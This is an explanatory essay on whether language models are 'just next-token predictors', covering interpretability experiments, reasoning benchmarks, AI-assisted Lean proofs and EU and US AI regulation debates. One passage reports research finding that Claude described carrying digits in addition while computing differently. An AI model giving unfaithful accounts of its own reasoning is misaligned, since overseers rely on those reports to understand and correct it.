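OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and "it only predicts the next word" soon became a standard description of chatbots. Tyler Austin Harper gave a full version of this claim in *The Atlantic* in June 2025, writing that large language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything and that they write by statistically guessing which word is likely to follow another. The journalist Kelsey Piper replied in 2026 with *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in *The Argument*. She called the claim "highbrow misinformation", a term Joseph Heath had used for statements that are rarely technically false but mislead educated readers.

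### How next-token prediction works

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a score as a candidate for the next one, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score sᵢ, its probability is

P(i) = e^sᵢ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃ + …),

where e is about 2.718. Suppose the text so far is "Three plus five equals" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. With made-up scores, the calculation looks like this:

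| Next token | Score s | e^s | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| eight | 3 | 20.1 | 84.4% |
| seven | 1 | 2.7 | 11.4% |
| ten | 0 | 1.0 | 4.2% |

The training text contains the true next token, so a program can measure how wrong the model's prediction was. The usual measure, called the loss, is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "eight", the loss is −ln 0.844, or 0.17. If it is "ten", the loss is 3.17. The program adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

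To write, the computer picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

This formula holds for any source of text, including a person, because anyone's next word has some probability given the words before it. It describes what a model must output but not how the model computes those probabilities. A model could give "eight" a high probability because it has memorised this sum or because it has learned to add.

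### What post-training changes

Piper installed GPT-2, a 2019 model trained only to predict text. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", it continued the sentence by describing "the first president ever to resign under fire", without giving a name. When she added a request for an answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 treated it as part of the document and continued with an invented story about a Mrs. Taylor and some old letters. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, answered in verse that the president was Rutherford B. Hayes. When she asked it to criticise the poem, it found faults in the metre and several clichés.

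GPT-2 was doing what its makers had trained it to do. On the web, a phrase like Piper's is more often part of a longer sentence than a question with the answer after it. Companies change this behaviour with post-training. They usually start by training the model on examples of instructions followed by good responses, using the same loss as before. Then they have the model write complete answers and give each one a score, based on human preferences or on an automatic check. If x is the prompt, y an answer and R(x, y) its score, the aim is to raise the average score,

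J = Σ P(y | x) × R(x, y),

where the sum covers all possible answers. For example, suppose a model answers a certain sum correctly 30% of the time, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Then J is 0.3. Training makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in its successful attempts, so J moves towards 1.

In this second kind of training, the model has no true next word to predict. It still outputs probabilities, but they no longer estimate how a document from the web would continue. So Piper was right that "next-token predictor" describes the first stage of training better than it describes the finished product.

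Her comparison exaggerates the effect of post-training, though, because GPT-2 is also far smaller than Claude and, as she acknowledged, a very weak predictor. Better evidence comes from comparisons in which size can't explain the improvement. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of raw GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a raw model that it had trained further using only automatically scored tasks. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics contest for school students rose from 15.6% to 71%.

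Piper also claimed that almost all of the intelligent behaviour people see in AI comes from post-training, the work done after the first stage. A reader objected that a raw model already contains almost all of the information. The reader was probably right about knowledge. In 2023, researchers at Meta and elsewhere turned a raw model into a fairly good assistant with only 1,000 examples, far too few to teach it the facts it used in its answers. Post-training clearly improves performance on hard problems, but researchers disagree about how often it creates new skills rather than making a model use existing ones more reliably.

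### The sceptic's reply

The same reader insisted that language models are next-token predictors at every stage, and that post-training only shifts the probabilities. This correctly describes the output. A finished assistant still scores possible tokens, and the computer still picks one and repeats the process.

Piper answered that an assistant can also write deliberately surprising text when asked. She concluded that prediction is an ability the model has rather than what the model is. But a request for surprising text is likely to be followed by surprising text, so a sceptic can accept her example and still hold that the model only predicts the next word.

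We can infer little about a language model's computation from the fact that it produces output one piece, or token, at a time. Deep Blue also made one move at a time, after examining positions many moves ahead. A language model does a great deal of computation for each token, and it can use what it has already written as notes for the next step. Researchers have developed ways to examine whether this computation takes account of anything beyond the next word.

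### Board positions in a model trained on Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games. The lists named the squares played, such as E3 or D3, but did not describe the board, the colours or the rules.

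The trained model's top choice for the next move was illegal only about 0.01% of the time. To find out whether it had memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained another copy only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. When they tested this copy on games that began with the fourth, its top choice was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They also looked for a representation of the board inside the model. After each move they recorded the numbers in one of the network's layers, and they trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to classify each square from these numbers as empty, black or white. The probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong. A probe trained the same way on an untrained model got about a quarter wrong.

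A probe can find information that a model contains but never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the numbers inside the model until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then let the model continue. Its predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to that position. Judged against that board, its predicted moves contained about 0.1 errors on average, compared with about 2.7 when the researchers left the numbers alone. Neel Nanda later found that the model keeps track of whose turn it is and represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

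This experiment is strong evidence because it changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. Like the octopus in Bender and Koller's story, the model had access only to messages, yet it had formed a usable picture of the board those messages described. Training on sequences can therefore produce a model of the world, so the claim in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" that a language model's text does not rest on one is false as a general statement.

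The claim may still be true of a particular model and subject. Othello is a small game with exact rules, and 20 million games cover it thoroughly. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi routes in New York. One gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from its answers included streets that don't exist. A driver could not have detected this from the model's usual directions, but when the researchers closed 1% of the real streets and forced detours, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

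### A rhyme chosen before the line

Anthropic published a similar investigation of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in March 2025. Its researchers built a simplified stand-in for the model from parts called features, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. They used the stand-in to form hypotheses about how Claude produced an answer, then tested them by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

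In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a first line ending in "grab it", and Claude completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. They had expected it to write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a different line that led sensibly to "green". They tried such changes on 25 poems, and Claude ended the line with the inserted word about 70% of the time.

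Claude still produced each line one token at a time, but the probabilities for its first word already depended on a word that would come several steps later. A model that predicts the next token can therefore also look ahead.

Another of the experiments supports a different kind of scepticism, because it gives users reason to distrust a model's account of its own reasoning even when its answer is right. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one set of features to estimate the size of the total and another to work out the last digit, then combined the results to get 95. When asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the units and carrying the one, as taught in school. That explanation did not match what it had done, because it had learned to explain addition from text written by people.

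Anthropic said its method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The company was also studying its own product and chose which examples to present. The poetry result is convincing mainly because the interventions worked, but it does not show how often models plan ahead in other kinds of writing.

### Strawberries, surgeons and the Tower of Hanoi

Sceptics point to simple tasks that capable models have failed. Many models could not count the r's in "strawberry". Others failed altered versions of an old riddle. In the original, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon at the hospital, who is the boy's mother, says, "That boy is my son." Some models still answered that the surgeon was the mother when the riddle said that the mother had died or that the surgeon was a man. One user concluded that AI was still at the stage of "pure regurgitation".

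In *Deflating Deflationism*, Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street examine the reasoning behind such examples. On this reasoning, a model with a certain ability should succeed at every task for which that ability is enough, so a model that fails one of these tasks probably lacks the ability and passed the others in some different way. They accept that this can be good reasoning. A student who does well only on one teacher's arithmetic tests, for example, may have memorised that teacher's questions.

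But a failure can have other causes. A model may receive "strawberry" as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. The surgeon error resembles a mistake that people make. When psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although the ark was Noah's, and this does not show that they cannot reason.

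These explanations can be used to defend the models' abilities, but not their reliability. Someone who needs to know how many letters a word has still gets the wrong number, whether the error comes from how the model splits text into tokens or from a lack of intelligence.

The most widely discussed evidence of this kind came from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues tested "reasoning models", which write out their working at length before they answer, on puzzles that could be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 and ten need 1,023.

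On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain puzzle size every model's score fell to zero. As they approached this point, the reasoning models began to write out less of their reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. They did no better when the researchers gave them the procedure for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence of a basic limit on how far the models' reasoning extends to harder problems.

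Alex Lawsen published a reply within days, with Claude's help and partly as a joke. It contained errors, but two of its objections were sound. In another of Apple's tests, about crossing a river, some of the larger puzzles had no solution, and Apple had counted the models' answers to them as failures. The longest Tower of Hanoi answers also exceeded Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens. A puzzle with 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, or more than 160,000 tokens at five tokens a move. When Lawsen instead asked models for a short program that would print the moves, they wrote one correctly.

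The length limit does not explain all the failures, because the models had already begun to fail on puzzles whose solutions would have fit within it. A simpler explanation for many of those failures is that small error rates compound. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of getting 1,023 moves in a row right (0.99¹⁰²³). At 99.9% per move, the chance is 36%. A model can therefore score zero on the whole puzzle despite considerable skill at each step, but it would still be unreliable for tasks that need a thousand correct steps.

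In November 2025, researchers at the company Cognizant tested whether the errors could be removed. They divided a puzzle with 20 discs into single moves and had several copies of a small language model vote on each one. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This shows that the collapse Apple found was a limit on models working alone in one long answer, and that the same technology could get past it when arranged differently. People had designed the division into steps, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could organise the work itself.

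Apple's results are still a fair description of particular models from the first half of 2025. They are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026, which have written mathematical proofs with far more steps than any puzzle in Apple's tests.

### Does the mechanism leave room for belief?

People who agree on what a chatbot can do may still disagree about whether it believes anything. Much of *Deflating Deflationism* is about attempts to settle this by pointing to how the system works or how its makers trained it. People who argue this way claim either that beliefs aren't needed to explain what a model does, or that a model that works or was trained that way can't have them.

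Suppose a chatbot states that Paris is the capital of France. A sceptic says that next-token prediction, or the multiplication of large tables of numbers, explains this without any need for a belief about Paris. This argument works only if accepting the sceptic's explanation means rejecting the one that cites a belief, and if the sceptic's explanation is the better one.

Grzankowski and three co-authors doubt that mechanical explanations of behaviour usually compete with explanations that cite beliefs and desires. A neuroscientist can describe the nerve signals that made a woman reach for a glass of water without showing that she wasn't thirsty. A sceptic who thinks a mechanical explanation shows that a language model has no beliefs must either say the same about people or explain the difference. The argument that a model was only trained to predict words has a similar weakness. Predicting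 the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" amounts to solving a small problem in logic, and training a model on such problems is no reason to deny that it learned to solve them.

The sceptic's explanation, that the model multiplies numbers, is simpler because it doesn't refer to beliefs. But it fits anything a model could write, so it predicts nothing in particular. Suppose a model correctly says where a character will look for a toy that someone moved while she was out of the room. If the model can track what other people believe, it should also pass new versions of this test, and researchers can check whether it does.

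Piper similarly writes that, for almost any task on a computer, people will predict Claude's behaviour best by expecting it to do what a very smart and very motivated person would do. Another of her readers thought this was an exaggeration and asked whether she would give Claude a credit card and let it book her flights and hotels. Both treated the comparison with human minds as a hypothesis that evidence could count against, which is more useful than a slogan that fits every outcome.

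The four are a little unfair to mechanical explanations, because they choose uninformative ones. A more detailed account can predict a great deal. Someone who knows how a model divides words into tokens can predict that it will have trouble counting letters, and someone who knows how Claude adds can predict which sums it is likely to get wrong. A sceptic who could explain most of a model's behaviour this well would have a strong case that talk of belief adds nothing, but "it's just next-token prediction" does not explain behaviour in that detail.

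The other argument is that a model's history or mechanism makes beliefs or understanding impossible. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model never learns by exchanging thoughts with anyone, so what it writes can't reflect any idea of what its reader is thinking. The four reply that this assumes its conclusion. A model might learn to represent what people want while learning to predict what they write. Training on human preferences makes this more likely, since a model scores better if it anticipates what the rater will like. The Othello model shows that a network can represent something not stated in its training data.

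Some sceptics argue instead that a system without a body can't feel pain. Language models have no bodies, but scientists disagree about whether pain requires one, so this argument can't settle whether the models can feel pain.

The four end with a position they call modest inflationism. They think people may reasonably say a model has beliefs in a thin sense, meaning that it has internal states that represent facts and affect its behaviour as beliefs do. The Othello model's record of a square comes close to this, because it represents a fact about the game and changing it changes which moves the model predicts. They also count as evidence the fact that so many people naturally speak of chatbots as believing and wanting things. This is the weakest part of their case, because people spoke of ELIZA in the same way, as the four acknowledge, and were wrong to do so.

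### What remains open about consciousness

The argument that mental states aren't needed to explain a chatbot's behavior works much better against claims of consciousness. For example, LaMDA said it was afraid of being turned off, and the human writing it learned from is enough to explain why. *Deflating Deflationism* accepts this version of the argument as plausible.

But discounting a piece of evidence for consciousness doesn't provide evidence against it. A chatbot's training would explain its words equally well whether or not it had experiences. Post-training makes its statements about feelings even less informative, because companies can train a model to claim feelings or to deny them.

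Many theorists think consciousness requires closely connected mental processes, sensitivity to emotion and some self-awareness. The four think current systems probably don't meet these requirements, but no theory of consciousness is generally accepted. The experiments on Othello and poetry don't help decide whether these systems are conscious, since a system could represent a board or plan a rhyme without experiencing anything.

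### Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics offers an unusually clear test of ability, because a computer can check a proof no matter how the author found it. Mathematicians write such proofs in languages like Lean, where a small program called the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones by fixed rules.

On 4 September 2026 Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which one of the sceptics on Armer's list had demanded from machines. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely by itself for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

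The code follows three mathematicians' 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's proof, so Claude did not discover the argument. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had a £1 million grant for a five-year project on the same theorem, explained this in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a review on his blog. Mathematically, he wrote, the work "tells us essentially nothing", since he had already been 99.9% sure that the theorem was proved. He was impressed that AI could now translate thousands of pages of difficult research into a form that computers can check. Nobody had managed this before, although it is correct to call it "just" translation.

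The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which followed on 20 November, was new. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a version for general readers, in which the number of primes up to n is very close to the number expected if each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. The error is never much larger than the square root of n. For n = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true number is 78,498, so the error is 129, compared with a square root of 1,000.

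Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof together with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge had noticed how to combine two ideas in a much simpler setting and steered the work towards a similar situation for the primes. Claude then supplied much of the rest, including steps in areas where Alpöge was not an expert. Although the proof was joint work, it rules out the idea that a language model can only repeat or rearrange mathematics that people have already worked out.

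Aaronson meant his title as a joke about people who call such systems parrots. Many readers missed the irony and scolded him for using a demeaning term for models that had just proved the Riemann hypothesis.

The checker makes a great difference because it lets a model try again until something passes, and a sceptic could still give it much of the credit. But it only rejects mistakes, and random guesses would never produce millions of lines of correct argument. The sceptic's stronger point is that most work has no such checker. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes using language models a great deal in research while being more suspicious of their arguments than of a trusted colleague's. In Idrissi's experience, a model can surround a single mistake with so much sensible mathematics that only an expert will find it.

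### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Much of the criticism of AI mathematics in late 2026 concerned the value of the proofs. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) called the release "industrial pollution" of mathematics, because it cost almost nothing to produce and would take people years to read. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis had argued that mathematicians come to accept a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof.

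DeMillo and Lipton did question whether such proofs are correct. An AI system may mistranslate a problem into Lean and then prove something else. The checker may also have faults. Earlier in 2026, Lean accepted an invalid AI-written disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and an independent checker called Nanoda missed the error too.

The checks on the Riemann proof dealt with both of these worries, which are reasonable in general. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which the Lean and Mathlib communities published a day after the announcement, describes the checks. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming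 languages accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The volunteers also ran the checks on a plain export of the proof, so hidden code in the original files could not interfere.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a further check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

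DeMillo and Lipton's other objection would apply even if every proof were perfect. They ask what use it is to know that a proof exists if nobody can read it. To them, a checked but unreadable proof conveys a single bit of information, "verified", and gives no more insight than the trillionth digit of π. People value proofs because they can apply the ideas to other problems.

This is a good reason to want a readable proof, but just knowing whether a statement is true can also be very useful. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, which was guaranteed to be right only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. Mathematicians now know that the test always works, even if they don't understand any of the new proof. Idrissi, who cares most about understanding why things are true, agrees that knowing that a statement is true can be enormously valuable in itself.

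In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede define a proof partly by whether mathematicians can understand and share it. Its special value is that, in principle, a person can work through it and see that the theorem is true without trusting anyone else. By this standard, 17 million lines of Lean are not a proof, even if every line is correct.

Most of these critics cannot fairly be accused of repeating the AI effect by changing the definition of a proof once a machine had produced one. DeMillo and Lipton had held their view for almost fifty years. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) made the same point about the Riemann hypothesis in October, a month before anyone had proved it, arguing that a correct but incomprehensible Lean proof "would not have the same value" as one that people could learn from. A drawback of the definition that De Toffoli and Duede propose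 is that the Riemann hypothesis would be known to be true, by very reliable means, and yet have no proof.

Their objection may also soon be out of date. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, but does not yet prove any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on 2 December, gives a short derivation that still lacks one essential estimate. For now, the complete argument is available only in Lean.

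## How low and high estimates of AI shaped the debate over regulation, 2021–2026

The European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, proposed an AI Act in April 2021, almost a year after GPT-3 came out. The proposal sorted AI by what people used it for. Software for screening job applicants, for example, would count as high-risk and have to meet strict requirements, but a spam filter would not. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to count as high-risk.

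This works badly for a language model, because the same model can screen applicants, filter spam and do thousands of other things. The draft asked the supplier of such a model only to cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies that built products on it. In *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, Coulter and Mukherjee found the word "chatbot" only once in the draft's 108 pages.

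Stuart Russell, who advised the Commission, had sent back 20 pages of comments on a draft. He objected that the law would miss most AI systems because it would not cover anything outside its list of high-risk uses, according to Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms*. The Commission's head of digital policy nevertheless called the law "future-proof".

Officials had decided in 2020 that AI was neither good nor bad in itself, so the law should regulate how it was used. They were thinking of systems that were each trained for one task. Nothing in this history suggests that they left out language models because they considered them mere autocomplete.

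### How Europe's lawmakers changed the draft

The governments of the member states, which meet in the Council of the EU, at first made the gap explicit. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) records that in November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed that selling a general-purpose system "should not, as such, trigger any of the requirements". The French presidency took the opposite approach, adding separate articles on these systems in a text that the Council of the EU (2022) circulated in May. The governments agreed on a common position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their position extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but a company could avoid them by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

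In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) uses this history to reject the common story that ChatGPT took European lawmakers by surprise. His employer, the Future of Life Institute, had pointed out the gap in August 2021. He argues that ChatGPT made an existing problem "politically impossible to ignore". Uuk has an interest here, since his institute campaigned for these rules, but the dates support him. He describes the Slovenian text as an early hint that general-purpose models might need their own rules, which is too generous because the text mainly exempted them.

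The European Parliament moved more slowly at first, then very quickly. In February 2023 Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading its work on the Act, told Reuters that the Act was "not going to" cover generative AI in depth. He said he was more afraid of Big Brother than of the Terminator. He had reportedly argued before ChatGPT's release that the law must cover the new models, which is hard to reconcile with what he told Reuters about generative AI. In March he and his colleague Brando Benifei proposed classing systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) quotes the conservative member Axel Voss, who objected that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all".

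In April a small group of members rewrote the relevant parts in 11 days. They dropped the high-risk label but required companies to disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. Under the position Parliament adopted in June, makers of large general-purpose models would also have to look for and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, with help from independent experts.

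That autumn France, Germany and Italy opposed strict rules for such models, fearing for their own start-ups. Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour marathon of talks (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). Under the final Act, all makers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Most must also document how they built and tested the model, though open-source models are generally exempt. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

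A model falls into this last group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A rough estimate of the total is

number of chips × operations per second on each chip × seconds of training.

For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would reach the threshold in about 29 days. The amount of computation used to train a model is easy to calculate, but it doesn't measure the danger the model poses. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computation, so a newer model below the threshold may be more capable than an older one above it. The Commission can therefore change the threshold or add models by other criteria, and a company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, when it gained the power to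 impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

### The pause letter and the parrot authors' reply

While the Parliament was reconsidering its draft, AI researchers began to argue in public about what the law should be for. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May. Elon Musk and Stuart Russell signed it, and so did Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel that saw no urgency in 2009. Gary Marcus, a psychologist well known for his low opinion of language models' reasoning, also signed, so he evidently did not think that weak reasoning made the models safe.

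The signatories asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and whether people should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They wanted independent audits of AI systems, watermarks on AI-generated text and images, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. They cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first to support their statement that AI can pose profound risks.

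The paper's four authors rejected the letter nine days later in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers.

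The four also argued that talk of powerful digital minds is itself harmful. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, they said such talk lures people into trusting ChatGPT uncritically and shifts responsibility from companies to machines. They wrote, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." The point about responsibility is sound, and someone who fears superintelligence can accept it. The point about trust is less certain, because in the 2025 experiment that presented language models as companions, people's beliefs about the models' minds changed much more than their reliance on them did.

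Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, when it gave about €3.5 million. That funding was a reason to examine the letter's arguments closely, but it does not make them wrong.

### The statement on extinction

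No major laboratory paused. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). It included no claim about what AI could already do. More than 350 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

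Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. Baker thought it distracted the public and regulators from harms such as stolen data and exploited labour. Academics made the same complaint in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, and researchers interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already voiced it in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

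The Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* added a political argument. It said the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged nations to compete for one, which brought technology companies investment and weakened the case for regulating them. It also said this image let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

The companies' conduct gave critics some reason to be suspicious. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category. In a 2022 paper for those officials, the company had written that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". OpenAI's chief executive could sincerely fear a future system and still consider GPT-3 fairly safe. But the alarming statement did not commit the company to anything, whereas it gave its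 low estimate when officials were deciding what rules it would have to follow.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) replied to *Nature* that, in risk management, the worse a possible accident is, the less likely it has to be before people can ignore it. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people. For a risk to everyone alive, Price suggested that even 1 in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight, would be a very crude upper limit on what is acceptable. The limit is so low because a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people gives an expected loss of 800 lives, compared with 0.07 for a 1 in 100 chance of killing seven.

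Price considered the objection that anyone could block any project by imagining a large enough disaster. He answered that many leading researchers took this risk seriously and did not consider its probability tiny. That is a good reason to study the risk, but it doesn't answer the complaint about distraction, because work on one real risk can still take time and money away from others. Two political scientists in Zurich tested part of that complaint.

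### Testing the distraction claim

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as a threat to human existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits, while the fourth group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

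If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should have become less worried about present harms. The differences from the group that read nothing were as follows:

| What people rated | Experiment | Change after reading about existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | First | +0.28 |
| The same | Third | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | First | +0.18 |
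| The same | Third | +0.12 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | Second | −0.42 |
| The same | Third | +0.11 |

The fall of 0.42 is the only result here that fits the distraction claim. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all 69 were false, three or four would be expected to look true by chance at the usual 5% level. After they corrected for this, the fall was just short of statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The rise of 0.12 was not significant after correction either. Participants in every group considered AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

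Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a person can rate both worries highly, while a parliament has limited time for hearings and a research council that funds one project has to turn down another. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions straight after one short reading, not after years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts their result for individuals but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

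Warnings of extinction may also be too weak to draw much attention away from other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, concluded that such warnings had not moved the public to sustained action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommended talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. They work for organisations that want the public to support AI regulation, so they had good reason to look for effective messages.

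### "It's math"

Opponents of regulation also used low estimates of AI. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm owns shares in many AI companies, published *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that AI "is math – code – computers", built and controlled by people, and that it would not want to kill anyone because it was not alive. Arthur Samuel had answered Norbert Wiener in much the same way in 1960. The weakness in both arguments is that a program can pursue a badly chosen goal without being alive or having a will.

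Andreessen combined this low estimate with a very high one. In the same essay, he expected AI to give every child a tireless tutor and every scientist a brilliant assistant. If AI is powerful enough to transform medicine and war, as he believed, the fact that it is mathematics doesn't prove it harmless.

Andrew Ng's company deeplearning.ai had already published *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, a letter complaining that "AI doomsayers" had framed the discussion better than optimists had. In 2024 the argument turned to SB 1047, a bill introduced by California state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

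Some opponents argued that the danger was imaginary. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that year that people needed at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before they worried about controlling superintelligence. Ng objected instead to regulating the technology rather than its uses. An electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, he said, and the law should regulate the bomb, not the motor. The European draft of 2021 followed the same principle, and Ng's approach leaves the same gap, because no one has the job of checking the model itself.

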